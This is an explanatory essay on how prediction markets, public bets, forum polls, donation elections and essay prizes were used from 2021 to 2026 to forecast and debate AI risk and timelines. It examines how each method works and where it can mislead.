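The Forecasting Research Institute itself dropped an important qualification from a forecast when it launched the expert panel. It had asked members what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that progress had matched a "rapid" scenario, and the average answer was 23%. The first version of its report presented this as the probability of rapid progress. But a member who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" would give the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that all of the panel will and a 77% chance that none will. Readers pointed out the mistake, and the institute restored the original wording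 in November 2025, according to a commenter on *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

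## 2021 to 2026: markets and bets on alignment questions

From late 2021, people in AI safety used prediction markets and bets to try to settle arguments that essays and surveys had left open. Markets and bets penalize bad estimates, whereas someone who says in a survey that AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone loses nothing if the figure is wrong.

### How a Manifold price moves

Most trades on Manifold are with an automated market maker, a program that holds a pool of Yes and No shares, each worth 1 mana if it turns out to be right. Under the usual rule, the number of Yes shares in the pool multiplied by the number of No shares must stay the same after every trade. *Designing Prediction Markets* derives this rule from the requirement that the price equal the probability. Manifold's *Guide to Market Types* describes a version of this rule, in use since March 2022, that also lets a market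 start at a probability other than 50%.

Suppose the pool holds 100 shares of each kind. The price of Yes is the fraction of the pool made up of No shares, so it starts at 50%. Ann thinks the true chance is 70% and spends 25 mana. The software turns this into 25 Yes and 25 No shares, since one share of each kind is always worth 1 mana together, and adds them to the pool. It then gives Ann Yes shares until the product is back to 100 × 100 = 10,000:

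Yes shares left in the pool = 10,000 / 125 = 80

Ann's shares = 125 − 80 = 45

new price = 125 / (125 + 80) ≈ 61%

If Ann is right that the probability is 70%, her shares are worth 0.7 × 45 = 31.5 mana on average, a profit of 6.5. She should keep buying until the price reaches 70%, which would take about 28 more mana. In a pool ten times as large, her first 25 mana would have moved the price only to 51%. The price in a thinly traded market, like most of those on LessWrong's annual review, may therefore be one person's opinion.

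Ann also has to guess how the market's creator will judge the outcome. Manifold's moderators overturn a creator's decision only in exceptional circumstances. If a creator asks whether alignment "looks solved" by 2030, the price is a forecast of that creator's verdict.

Play money gives traders less reason to be careful. *Predicting the future with the power of the internet* accepts this, but argues that internet points still work well enough to produce calibrated probabilities. Users can also earn mana without being right. They can get up to 25 a day just for making a prediction every day, which would cover Ann's whole trade.

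### Who ends up with the mana

In 2024 a critic on the EA Forum argued that this undermined Manifold's main selling point, that mana should accumulate with good forecasters and give them more influence over prices. The critic said people could get mana without forecasting well by writing popular questions, betting on personal goals they controlled, or playing "whalebait" markets, where the outcome depended on how much the richest users spent. They could also borrow mana, gamble it, and abandon the account if they lost. In a forecasting contest run by Astral Codex Ten, Manifold had done worse than a simple average of the same number of entrants.

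The fullest reply came from a user whose account was called Manifold user. It was apparently not an official company account, although the user wrote "we did make all of these changes". The user agreed that the contest result was bad, but said most of the current top traders had been inactive at the time or had too little mana to move prices. The user also said most of the loopholes had closed: creators now paid for their own pools, the site hid whalebait, and nobody could go into debt because the site no longer gave loans. These are good answers to the complaints about future mana, but people who had profited under the old rules kept what they had.

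One of the fixes did not last. Manifold now offers free daily loans to everyone and larger ones to paying members, and a balance can go negative, according to its current FAQ. Loans are useful because without them traders avoid questions that will tie up their mana for years, including most questions about advanced AI. But Premium subscribers can borrow up to three times their equity, while free users can borrow only as much as their equity, so a subscription can buy influence over prices.

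### Nobody collects on extinction

Changing the supply of mana cannot fix a market on human extinction, because Yes shares pay only if everyone is dead. Suppose Ann gives a 20% chance that AI will kill everyone before 2030, and the market price is 7%. By her estimate, 100 Yes shares cost 7 mana and are worth 20 on average, but if she buys them, she loses 7 mana in every future where she is alive. If she instead spends 93 mana on 100 No shares, she gains 7 in each of those futures.

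Ann should therefore buy No despite her own belief, and so should everyone else, whatever they believe. This should push the price towards zero until the remaining profit is too small to be worth the wait. At a price of 7%, a trader who buys No gains 7 mana on 93 over four years, which is less than 2% a year. Some people also buy Yes at a loss to draw attention to the danger. The price could therefore be 7% whether traders believe the risk is 0.1% or 50%.

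Some users tried to avoid this by promising to cancel the market before the deadline, which returns everyone's stake. A list of related questions beside Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* showed 7% for an ordinary market on AI wiping out humanity by about 2030, and 12% for one due to be cancelled in 2027. One would expect a gap in this direction if worried traders dislike losing mana. But cancellation also removes the reward for being right, so the second market is closer to a poll in which users with more mana get more votes.

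Real money doesn't help either. *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience*, a 2026 proposal, considers adding $1 million of liquidity to each of 100 questions about AI on Polymarket, a real-money site, which would make prices much harder to manipulate. A commenter objected that nobody would bet on a position they cannot win, and that this problem affects more than questions about total extinction. On a question about whether the world's population will fall by 10%, traders would ignore the cases in which everyone dies, even if those were the most likely way for it to happen. The objection is much weaker for questions about, say, a cyberattack that does $1 billion of damage, since almost everyone would survive to collect their winnings.

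### Paying the pessimist first

A private bet can avoid the problem if the optimist pays in advance. The economist Bryan Caplan published the terms of one in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2017). Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface then.

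The bet works like a loan that the borrower repays only if the world survives. Doubling $100 in 13 years takes a return of about 5.5% a year after inflation, and Caplan described the deal as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below that. If people could otherwise earn 2% a year, the $200 would be worth about $155 in 2017 money, so Yudkowsky comes out ahead on average if the chance of survival is below 100/155, or about 65%. The terms therefore suit anyone who puts the risk above 35%, and accepting them doesn't show whether someone puts it at 40% or 99%. Yudkowsky also gave a partly joking reason for the bet, which was to use Caplan's record of never losing a public bet to save the world.

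Caplan made the same kind of bet with Greg Colbourn in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), paying $250 for $500 in 2030. Because repayment is less than four years away, Colbourn is borrowing at about 19% a year or more, and the risk would have to be around 46% for him to break even. He had already accepted a larger bet, described in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, that runs to the end of 2027. Colbourn thought AGI was at most five years away and had about a 90% chance of bringing doom. His opponent put the risk of human extinction at one in ten million a year and hoped to raise money for animal welfare. If people are still alive in 2028, that will count against Colbourn's view, but it will hardly help anyone choose between a risk of one in ten million and a risk of one in ten, because survival was much the likelier result under both.

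A common objection is that a pessimist who can get a bank loan at a lower rate should borrow from the bank instead of betting. Caplan remarked that he had never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their last years. This is some evidence that people don't act on their stated probabilities, but it is weaker than it sounds, because someone who sees a 40% chance of doom also sees a 60% chance of having to repay the debt, and may not want a more lavish life anyway.

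### Fifteen ways for things to go well

Yudkowsky opened a Manifold market on what the reason will be if AGI has an okay outcome. He wrote 15 answers, labelled A to O, and the market also includes an option for something wonderful that none of them describes well. An outcome is "okay" if existing people don't die or suffer some other awful fate, and the future achieves at least 20% of the value it could have had. A reader on LessWrong pointed out that a perfected human civilisation spanning hundreds of galaxies could fall short of the 20% threshold. Yudkowsky called the threshold arbitrary and personal.

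These prices come from three copies of the Manifold page for *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, which show 559, 582 and 593 traders. The copies with 559 and 593 traders both date from after July 2025.

| Why things went well | 559 traders | 582 traders | 593 traders |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| J. Training an AI on human data and rewarding it for being nice "just works" | 17% | 17% | 19% |
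| C. Ordinary alignment is easier than Yudkowsky predicts | 15% | 13% | 9% |
| M. AI does people's "alignment homework" | 13% | – | 9% |
| I. Progress is gradual enough to experiment safely | 8% | – | 18% |
| D. Early AGIs can't align their successors either, and help people solve the problem | 1.2% | 11% | 1.3% |
| Something else wonderful | 8% | – | 16% |

The question avoids part of the extinction problem. Every answer pays only in futures where people survive, so the fear of being dead doesn't favour one answer over another. It still has problems as a forecast, because the market doesn't close until 2200, the answers overlap, and somebody would have to decide which story best explained humanity's survival. One reader asked whether Yudkowsky planned to have the AI resolve the market.

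The prices were also easy to move. Option D rose ninefold and fell back while only 34 people joined the market. One trader reported buying option E, in which an unaligned AI's strange goals happen to produce a good universe, until its price rose from 1% to 8%. It was back at 1.3% in the latest copy. Another trader, Krantz, said the main aim of betting in these markets was to convey information to people with influence over research. Someone else asked whether this kind of betting harmed the reputation of prediction markets.

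In a second version, users could write their own answers, and slogans rose to the top. In Manifold's copy of that page, the leading answer, at 15%, was "We create a truth economy", which links to one of Krantz's markets. "Eliezer finally listens to Krantz" was second at 14%.

The first market was more useful as a list of scenarios than as a forecast. In 2023, a LessWrong user sorted its answers and found that about three-quarters of the probability on the named scenarios was on ones the user thought relied mostly on luck, a result worth debating even if the prices are inaccurate.

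### Gold at the Olympiad

Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagreed over whether AI improves in sharp jumps, and they looked for a bet that would test this. In November 2021 they found that their forecasts differed on how AI would do at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Christiano recorded the disagreement in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). He gave an AI an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Christiano put the chance of an AI solving the contest's hardest problem at 4%.

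In July 2025 OpenAI and Google each announced a gold-medal score of 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025) reports that three former medallists graded the proofs from OpenAI's model. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, notes that Google's model solved the same five problems and that both models missed the sixth. Christiano agreed that he had lost the bet. Yudkowsky's 16% forecast was also well above what either group in the 2022 persuasion tournament had given.

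The result was twice as likely under Yudkowsky's forecast as under Christiano's, so a reader who had trusted them equally might now give Yudkowsky two-thirds of the weight. If no AI had won, the ratio would have been only 92 to 84 in Christiano's favour. A commenter thought two to one was far too strong, since neither man had studied the question for long, and suggested about 1.05 to one, which would raise Yudkowsky's weight from 50% to 51%. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable for people not to change their minds much.

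He had good reasons. In a comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he explained that he had first thought gold was out of reach by 2025, but raised his estimate within a week after looking at old problems and medal thresholds. No news about AI prompted the change, so his number was partly a judgement about the contest. He had also expected that if an AI won, it would probably be a traditional theorem prover in a year with convenient problems. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), OpenAI's winner was a language model, and the company said it used only general-purpose techniques.

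Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five solved problems were all easier than the hardest one that Google's specialised AlphaProof had solved in 2024, while the sixth was much harder. The contest therefore had no problem of the right difficulty to show whether the new models were better. The bet did commit Christiano to revising his broader forecasts about AI. He had written that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a very abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%.

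### Seven milestones

In April 2022 a LessWrong post put the chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years at more than 30%, and urged EA leaders to "pull the short-timelines fire alarm". Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu responded with *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. They bet that at most one of seven things would happen: a high score on each of the MMLU, MATH and APPS tests, Olympiad gold, a training run costing $1 billion, a robot that could unload a dishwasher at nearly human speed, and a Tesla that could drive itself with fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

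They offered even odds for the period to 2026, and three to one in their own favour for the period to 2030. One person took each bet. The person who took the 2030 bet risked $1,500 to win $500, which makes sense only if you are at least 75% sure of winning. Critics said that a person could believe the original 30% claim and still refuse to bet. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who expected AGI soon should consider them easy to reach. One critic disagreed, arguing that an AI could take over the world through software without being able to wash dishes.

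Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, long before either deadline. Barnett found that he had misjudged nearly all the tests. For example, he had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH as competition-level, and only when he downloaded it did he see that much of it was routine calculation. His median date for AI that scores very highly on college exams moved from about 2030 to 2025, and for AI that radically transforms human life from about 2070 to 2047. The milestones were a much better test of the first forecast than of the second. Three years after the offer, a commenter noted that AI had met all the benchmark milestones but not the ones for the robot and the car.

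The offer affected the discussion before anyone knew who would win. A moderator put it on LessWrong's front page because he was excited about bets on timelines, while the fire-alarm post it answered stayed on its author's personal blog. One commenter complained that this gave the bet a karma boost and made its side look better supported. Another objected that people were upvoting both posts to cheer for their own side. The fire-alarm post's author retracted it, mainly because it wasn't constructive, and praised the offer as a better way to argue. The people who offered the bet then lost it. Readers who had taken the offer as evidence for long timelines were misled by a bet that came with almost no argument, though the loss does not prove that the alarm was justified.

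### Betting on growth

More recent bets concern the economy, which is closer to what the two sides disagree about. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if US output per person grows by at least 15% in any year by the end of 2033, so the bet favours them only if the chance of that is above 20%. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a bet in which Karnofsky gets $5,000 from Caplan if dramatic economic change comes by the end of 2044, with Caplan himself as the judge.

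Economic growth might also have been a better test of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano than mathematics was. Yudkowsky thought the world economy was more likely to double in a four-year period before the end of the world if Christiano's view was right than if his own was. Christiano was happy to bet on fast growth, but could not find terms under which Yudkowsky would be paid before the world was about to end.

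## 2023 to 2026: forum polls on what deserves priority

From 2023, LessWrong and the EA Forum asked members to vote under their own names on questions such as whether alignment researchers should work at AI companies or at universities, and how much charitable money should go to the welfare of AI systems. People cannot bet on these questions because no event will settle them.

In 2023, LessWrong's *Poll For Topics of Discussion and Disagreement* invited readers to post short claims and vote on one another's. Readers upvoted topics they wanted discussed and separately marked whether they agreed or disagreed, so they could ask for a debate on a claim they rejected. The aim was to find claims that attracted both interest and disagreement. One was that AI safety groups at universities help reduce AI risk. Another was that AI is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe without killing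 everyone.

Some of the claims were hard to answer with a single vote. One claim was that safety-minded researchers should give the big AI labs somewhat more priority than they do now over independent work, alignment-focused labs and academia. Someone who preferred a big lab to a university, but an alignment-focused lab to both, had no good way to vote on it. A reader who liked the thread complained that claims posted early had an advantage because more people saw them, and that it was hard to ignore the names of people who had agreed or disagreed.

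### A slider for AI welfare

The EA Forum introduced its own polling tool in July 2024. A banner on the front page showed a line from disagreement to agreement, and members placed their profile pictures on it. They could move their pictures as often as they liked during the week, and had to click a button to see where others stood. The forum had debated pausing AI in September 2023, before the tool existed, and there seems to be no published count of readers' positions on that question.

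The first statement was "AI welfare should be an EA priority". In a footnote to *Announcing AI Welfare Debate Week (July 1-7)*, Toby Tremlett defined a priority as something that should get 5% of the movement's unrestricted talent and 5% of its unrestricted funding, where "unrestricted" meant open to whichever cause looked best.

The organiser had hoped for 50 participants and got 558 voters, according to the *AI Welfare Debate Week retrospective*. Of these, 53 moved their pictures by at least a quarter of the slider's length in a single change. That was twice the target for changes of that size, but the count includes moves in both directions, so it doesn't show which way opinion shifted. The forum published the final positions as a chart, without an average. It also tried to rank posts by how much they had changed people's votes, but only 30 users named a post when they changed their vote,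 and the debate announcement ranked second.

Readers disagreed about what they were voting on. One calculated that 5% of funding would mean finding about $10 million to spend on AI welfare by the end of 2025. A commenter on *Making AI Welfare an EA priority requires justifications* thought it would mean $50 million a year, more than such a young field could use well. Another reader pointed out that the proposal would take 0.5% of the movement's total resources if 10% of them were unrestricted, and 4.5% if 90% were.

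The scale was also ambiguous. A reader who supported spending 3% but not 5% felt obliged to choose the far end of "disagree", which would look like opposition to the whole cause. Tremlett suggested treating partial agreement as support for some percentage below 5%, but the reader replied that others would take it as agreement with 5% under certain conditions. Tremlett could not change the banner by then because too many people had already voted. A vote against the statement could therefore have come from someone who wanted to spend much more on AI welfare than the movement was spending.

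### Extinction or a better future

In March 2025 the forum asked members to vote on a statement that favoured "reducing the chance of our extinction" over "increasing the value of futures where we survive" "on the margin". This meant that voters should consider where the next person or funder without a preference would do the most good. *Best of*, the forum's round-up of the week, shows the final vote as a picture, but the forum does not appear to have published an average or a count of how many people changed position.

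The word "our" caused the most confusion. In a footnote, *Discussion Thread* (Tremlett, 2025) defined it as all intelligent life originating on Earth, including AI, so it would count as survival if an AI killed every human and carried on by itself. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt thought AI risk deserved the most attention, but voted "disagree" because, under this definition, work on AI risk was mostly about improving the futures in which "we" survive. One user thought he had read the scale backwards. William Kiely ignored the footnote because he thought it was too far from the ordinary meaning of extinction, and voted "fairly strongly agree". Two people who wanted more work on AI risk could therefore vote on opposite sides.

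Tremlett considered changing the definition so that an AI takeover would count as extinction unless the AI was conscious or morally valuable. Cotton-Barratt objected that people who disagree about what is morally valuable would then disagree about what the question meant.

Voters also started from very different forecasts. Matthew Barnett thought it extremely unlikely that all intelligent life, including AI, would disappear within several decades. Greg Colbourn, who had bet on the end of the world, put the chance of extinction within five years at more than 50% unless people acted to prevent it. He thought the poll would reveal little unless voters also gave their estimates of the risk. Several others said they prioritized preventing extinction mainly because they doubted anyone could predictably improve the distant future. One of them, Buck, thought improving good futures was probably more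 important but much harder. These voters may have disagreed with those on the other side only about what was possible.

In *jackva's Quick takes*, the user jackva questioned whether the debate was worth having, because few projects clearly serve one aim rather than the other. jackva also feared that publicly weighing extinction against other losses would make the movement look out of touch. The organiser replied that debate weeks were for people already in the movement, and that this question might get them to examine assumptions they had never thought through.

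### The topics that won and the topic that ran

Tremlett's *Vote on our next debate week (CLOSED)* (2026) let forum members choose the subject of the next AI debate. The leading proposal, with 59 karma, was about whether countering democratic backsliding had become more urgent than the movement's traditional long-term concerns. The second, with 36, was a claim that policy work on AI safety was currently more effective than technical alignment work. The third, with 28, was about whether a future in which AI goes well for humans would also be good for other sentient beings.

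The Centre for Effective Altruism vetoed the first two. It had reserved the right to do so for legal or practical reasons, but Tremlett (2026) said in *Help me refine the Forum's-choice debate topic* that he could share little about why. A reader called unexplained vetoes "potentially corrosive" to the community's good faith. The forum therefore held a public vote on AI's effect on animals rather than on whether policy or technical work deserved more effort, a question that members had preferred and that bears more directly on what safety researchers should do.

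The final statement, debated from 23 to 29 March 2026, was "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll go well for animals". An earlier draft included "probably", defined as a 70% chance. The organiser left "AGI" and "goes well" undefined and asked voters to explain their interpretations. One voter in the *AGI and Animals discussion thread* saw a slight majority on the "disagree" side, with clusters at "mostly disagree" and "slightly agree". The forum again published the final vote as a picture.

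### What a place on the line means

A single line cannot show separately how strongly people hold a view and how sure they are of it. In a smaller poll in 2025, Tremlett asked whether "AGI by 2028 is more likely than not". One voter put the chance at about 40%. Strictly, that voter should have disagreed completely because 40% is less than half, but they chose weak disagreement because it is close to half. Tremlett had decided against making this a full debate week because he thought the slider was a poor way to collect forecasts.

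People could also vote in the middle for different reasons. In the debate on animals, one voter did so to hedge between two interpretations. The first required that whatever makes AGI go well for humans also help animals, while the second required only that a good outcome for humans be evidence of a good one for animals. Another voted "0% agree" because they were confident that nobody should rely on either answer. Someone who had never thought about the question could have voted the same way.

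Several users asked for a second axis to show confidence. Tremlett replied with a spoof announcement in which he designed the axis, then found he also wanted to show how central each belief was to a voter's other views. In the spoof, he added a heart-rate monitor and a four-dimensional cube, and withdrew the feature after a test user went into cardiac arrest. The joke suggests stopping at one axis because there is always something else to measure, but it is no evidence that a confidence axis would fail. One reader replied that a two-dimensional slider could still be useful. In a serious reply to another suggestion, Tremlett said he liked to track one fairly unified thing along the line. He thought that could be strength of agreement, provided voters agreed on what the statement meant. Voters in the AI debates often disagreed about the meaning.

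Attaching names to votes let people ask voters about their choices, but it also made voting a way to show which group one belonged to. During an October 2024 debate on whether an extra $100 million would do more good for animals or for global health, Chappell said in *Richard Y Chappell's Quick takes* that he might have subconscious worries about this. He felt more at home with the global health side, and thought this probably affected his answer, though it shouldn't.

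That debate also has the clearest published result. The 564 votes averaged 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, in favour of animals. Slattery, in *PeterSlattery's Quick takes*, called the emerging result strong evidence that most people in effective altruism thought animal welfare was undervalued relative to global development. He argued that a large community can learn more easily from a vote count than from hundreds of essays. But the voters were self-selected, whereas the expert surveys on AI risk at least had a list of people invited. The 146 voters who left comments averaged 0.72, so their views were similar on average to those of people who only voted. Neither figure measures the views of members who ignored the banner.

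The forum later let any author put a poll slider in a post. According to *Using the EA Forum's Poll Feature*, asking people to explain their votes was surprisingly effective at getting comments. One user, EdoArad, said he cared more about hearing new arguments in debate weeks than about measuring the community's opinion. The polls were better at bringing out arguments than at measuring opinion, because an explanation is useful even when no one can interpret the average.

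### Votes that moved money

None of these polls allocated any funds. The nearest the AI welfare vote came was when an organisation asked for the public results in a more readable form to help with its fundraising. In the forum's donation elections, by contrast, the result decided who got paid:

| Year | Voters | Winners |
|---|---:|---|
| 2023 | 341 | Rethink Priorities ($12,848), Charity Entrepreneurship's Incubated Charities Fund ($11,351), Animal Welfare Fund ($10,657) |
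| 2024 | 485 | Rethink Priorities ($9,484), Animal Welfare Fund ($8,271), Shrimp Welfare Project ($7,844) |
| 2025 | 314 | Animal Welfare Fund ($6,694), Shrimp Welfare Project ($4,260), Against Malaria Foundation ($4,260) |

The three elections distributed about $76,000. No winner was mainly an AI safety organisation, though Rethink Priorities studies many subjects and had proposed a $60,000 survey of Americans' views on possible AI sentience. The forum accepted votes only from people who had registered before a set date, to stop anyone opening extra accounts.

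In the forum's 2023 donation election, voters divided points among the candidates, and when a candidate dropped out, its points passed to the voter's other choices. The best-placed candidate with a strong focus on AI was probably the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many grants for AI safety. *Winners in the Forum's Donation Election (2023)* describes a rough recount that turned the points into rankings, in which the fund came fourth. The fund began to reach the top three if a vote for a candidate counted only when the voter had given it at least 20% of their points. Its support was evidently concentrated among people who liked it a lot, so its place depended on the counting rule.

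In 2024 the forum switched to the ranked ballots it used again in 2025, with the candidate that had the fewest first choices dropping out in each round. PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, did well at first. Tremlett (2024), in *2024 Donation Election Results*, gives these figures for the six leading candidates:

| Candidate | First choices | Ballots that ranked it |
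|---|---:|---:|
| Animal Welfare Fund (won) | 60 | 251 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 44 | 187 |
| PauseAI US | 43 | 166 |
| Shrimp Welfare Project (won) | 36 | 260 |
| Rethink Priorities (won) | 32 | 249 |
| Wild Animal Initiative | 24 | 192 |

PauseAI US had more first choices than two of the winners but appeared on far fewer ballots, so it could pick up fewer votes as others were eliminated. When the Against Malaria Foundation was eliminated in the last round, 27 of its ballots went to Rethink Priorities and 21 to the other two winners. PauseAI US also faced strong opposition, with ten of the 44 people who ranked every candidate putting it last, twice as many as for any other candidate. People who rank dozens of charities are unusual, but their rankings fit comments that described the group's work as anything from pivotal to harmful.

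The elections had their own distortions. A participant in the *Donation Election Discussion Thread* complained that the vote was a popularity contest, with people picking organisations they had heard of or that belonged to their "team". In 2024, 126 of the 485 ballots ranked none of the winners, so those voters had no say in how the money was finally divided. A reader of *Donation Election how to vote* (2024) asked why the forum was encouraging tactical voting with real money.

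These results don't show that voters considered AI risk unimportant. One 2023 voter who worked on AI risk supported animal charities to show that animals belonged among the movement's central concerns. Another thought that most organisations working on extinction risks were short of talented people rather than small donations. A third expected other people to support long-term causes and used their own vote to balance that support. All three were deciding where a few thousand extra dollars would help most, rather than how large a danger is or where a researcher should spend a career.

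The fund shrank every year. Only 44 people donated to it in 2025, according to Tremlett's *Donation Election 2025 Winners* (2025). The EA Forum's list of events for the 2026 giving season includes a "Donation celebration" but no election.

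## 2022 to 2026: did forecasts change decisions?

The EA Forum's donation elections distributed about $76,000 in three years. In September 2022 a single funder offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could change its mind about the future of AI.

The funder was the Future Fund, which gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022), in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, listed three forecasts and how far an argument had to move them to win:

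| Forecast | Current figure | To win $500,000, move it to | To win $1.5 million, move it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, people lose control of it, causing extinction or drastically limiting humanity's future | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by January 2100 | 60% | 30% | – |

The figures were Nick Beckstead's own. He described them as odds at which he would bet either way, not as results from a detailed model. But the fund said different answers would change how it allocated hundreds of millions of dollars.

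On the first question, the top prize was easier to win by arguing that the risk was lower than by arguing that it was higher. A 15% probability means odds of about 0.18 to 1. Lowering it to 3% meant dividing those odds by about 6, while raising it to 75% meant multiplying them by 17.

The fund judged the entries and allowed no appeals, but it did not plan to read every one. It expected big winners to be people whose arguments had attracted a lot of positive attention or who had been recommended by people it trusted. A panel of superforecasters would also review some of the highly upvoted or nominated entries, and could recommend $200,000 or more for someone the fund had passed over. Karma would therefore have affected which arguments the judges read.

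One EA Forum user worried that the prize would tempt people to predict what AI would do instead of working on making it safe. Someone replied that if the fund came to believe the risk was very high, it might spend almost all its money on AI, which could do more good than the lost research would have. The first user soon came to think the objection was less important.

FTX filed for bankruptcy that November, so nobody found out whether the prize would have worked. The fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes would very probably never be paid. One entrant had already spent a couple of weeks on research and had planned five more.

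### Open Philanthropy's contest

Within weeks Open Philanthropy promised a smaller replacement for the FTX fund's contest. Schukraft (2022), in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, said that work posted since the FTX announcement would be eligible. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, offered $225,000 for six essays on two questions much like the FTX fund's: the chance of AGI by 2043, and the chance of an existential catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070. Open Philanthropy employees judged the essays. Essays could also win by clarifying a concept or identifying what a disagreement depended on, and did not have to move a probability past a threshold.

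*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reported that the contest drew 135 entries and awarded two first prizes of $50,000 each. One went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow for an essay about interest rates. They argued that people who expect AI to make them either rich or dead will save less, which should push rates up. Because rates were not high enough, they inferred that markets were not pricing in such AI within 30 years. The other first prize went to Quintin Pope for an essay arguing against comparing AI training to evolution. One of the other four winners put the chance of AI deceiving its developers during training at under 1% by default.

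The winners were more sceptical about AI risk than the judges, and a reader asked how much less worried Open Philanthropy now was. Schukraft answered that the entries together had not moved the judges' views "a ton". The judges had been looking for the best challenges to their own opinions, so they could reward an essay without accepting its conclusion. Schukraft did not name any grant that the essays had changed.

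Some readers doubted the contest would benefit anyone. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that nobody outside the panel knew which arguments the judges had found convincing, and expected most of the effort to be wasted. Another commenter feared that people would defer to the judges and put weak essays on reading lists. The interest-rate essay was especially controversial. One critic said it was already obvious that investors weren't expecting AGI, because otherwise they would have been paying far more for AI companies. Matthew Barnett thought the prospect of AGI might even lower interest rates, if it made people more eager to invest.

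Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for the 2022 persuasion tournament, which it called the best recent challenge to its view of AI. The tournament's superforecasters thought human extinction from AI was very unlikely. Open Philanthropy had already recommended a $6.3 million grant for the institute's future research in December 2022, so the contest did not cause that grant.

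### A former top trader wants the funding stopped

Marcus Abramovitch (2026) argued in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* that forecasting had received far too much money, and estimated that effective altruists had spent nearly $100 million on it. He had led Manifold's trader rankings for about a year and made tens of thousands of dollars on Polymarket, so he stood to gain status if people thought forecasting was useful.

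Abramovitch looked for cases where somebody made a forecast and then a demonstrably better decision, and found very few. By comparison, animal charities could point to hundreds of millions of hens out of cages, and malaria charities to about 200,000 lives saved. He accepted that funders should sometimes take risks for a rare, huge success, but he thought they should stop if it didn't come. He also noticed that most of the money had gone to platforms and tools. If funders badly needed answers, he argued, they would have paid forecasters or subsidised markets on important questions instead.

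His explanation was that forecasting had become part of the community's culture, like living in group houses. Forecasting is fun, and people can feel they are improving the world's knowledge when they move a market on AI from 57% to 53%.

The $100 million figure is rough. Abramovitch had written that the Swift Centre, which makes forecasts for organisations, had received millions of dollars. The centre replied that it had not and that most of its income came from clients, and Abramovitch promised to correct the claim. Another commenter estimated that forecasting received perhaps $10 million a year of the money available for AI and the long-term future, and considered that reasonable. Even that estimate counted METR, which tests AI systems, and *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI advances very fast, so the total depends heavily on what people count as forecasting.

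Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, made the largest cut in funding, which Abramovitch's essay did not cause. On 25 February 2026, in an update to its *Request for Proposals* for AI forecasting tools, it announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. A commenter under the essay put the fund's 2025 grants at $15.9 million. Abramovitch was pleased about the closure but still expected the funder to make at least $5 million of forecasting grants in 2026 or 2027. The commenter thought future grants might be more useful, since they would presumably have to meet the same standards as grants for other work. Coefficient Giving describes using forecasts in its own grantmaking, so the closure does not mean it lost faith in them altogether.

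### Secret cases and public citations

Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, began a long reply by disclosing his conflict of interest. He shared many of Abramovitch's concerns and said that forecasting's impact had been far from what he had dreamed of, but he argued that much of its impact was confidential. He said the institute had advised senior US national security officials, informed research at American and British government agencies, and informed AI companies' rules about which safeguards they need as their models become more capable.

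Rosenberg's most useful example, which he could discuss publicly, was that the persuasion tournament had partly inspired Open Philanthropy to invite proposals for better AI benchmarks. Forecasters had predicted that AI would reach top scores on most existing tests within a few years, and their disagreements about AI's eventual impact hardly depended on those scores. Rosenberg said Open Philanthropy had told the institute that the tournament played a role, and the public invitation cites it. The forecasters had underestimated progress on several benchmarks, but a more accurate forecast would have strengthened the case for harder tests, so their mistake did not lead to a bad decision here.

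Rosenberg also listed citations in the *International AI Safety Report*, RAND reports and major newspapers. He thought the fair comparison was with think tanks and data publishers such as Our World in Data, whose benefits are spread too widely to trace easily. The comparison is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether the money was well spent, because Rosenberg himself had been disappointed by most attempts to evaluate such organisations.

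Abramovitch answered that it is hard to convince people of something when their jobs depend on not believing it. He advised anyone employed in forecasting to assume that they overrate it. Rosenberg's examples could be true despite the conflict of interest, but the conflict matters more when outsiders can't check them. Rosenberg said the institute had shown most of its confidential cases to its funders and asked them to assess the value. That is better than no check, but the funders had already chosen to support the institute and may also have wanted good news.

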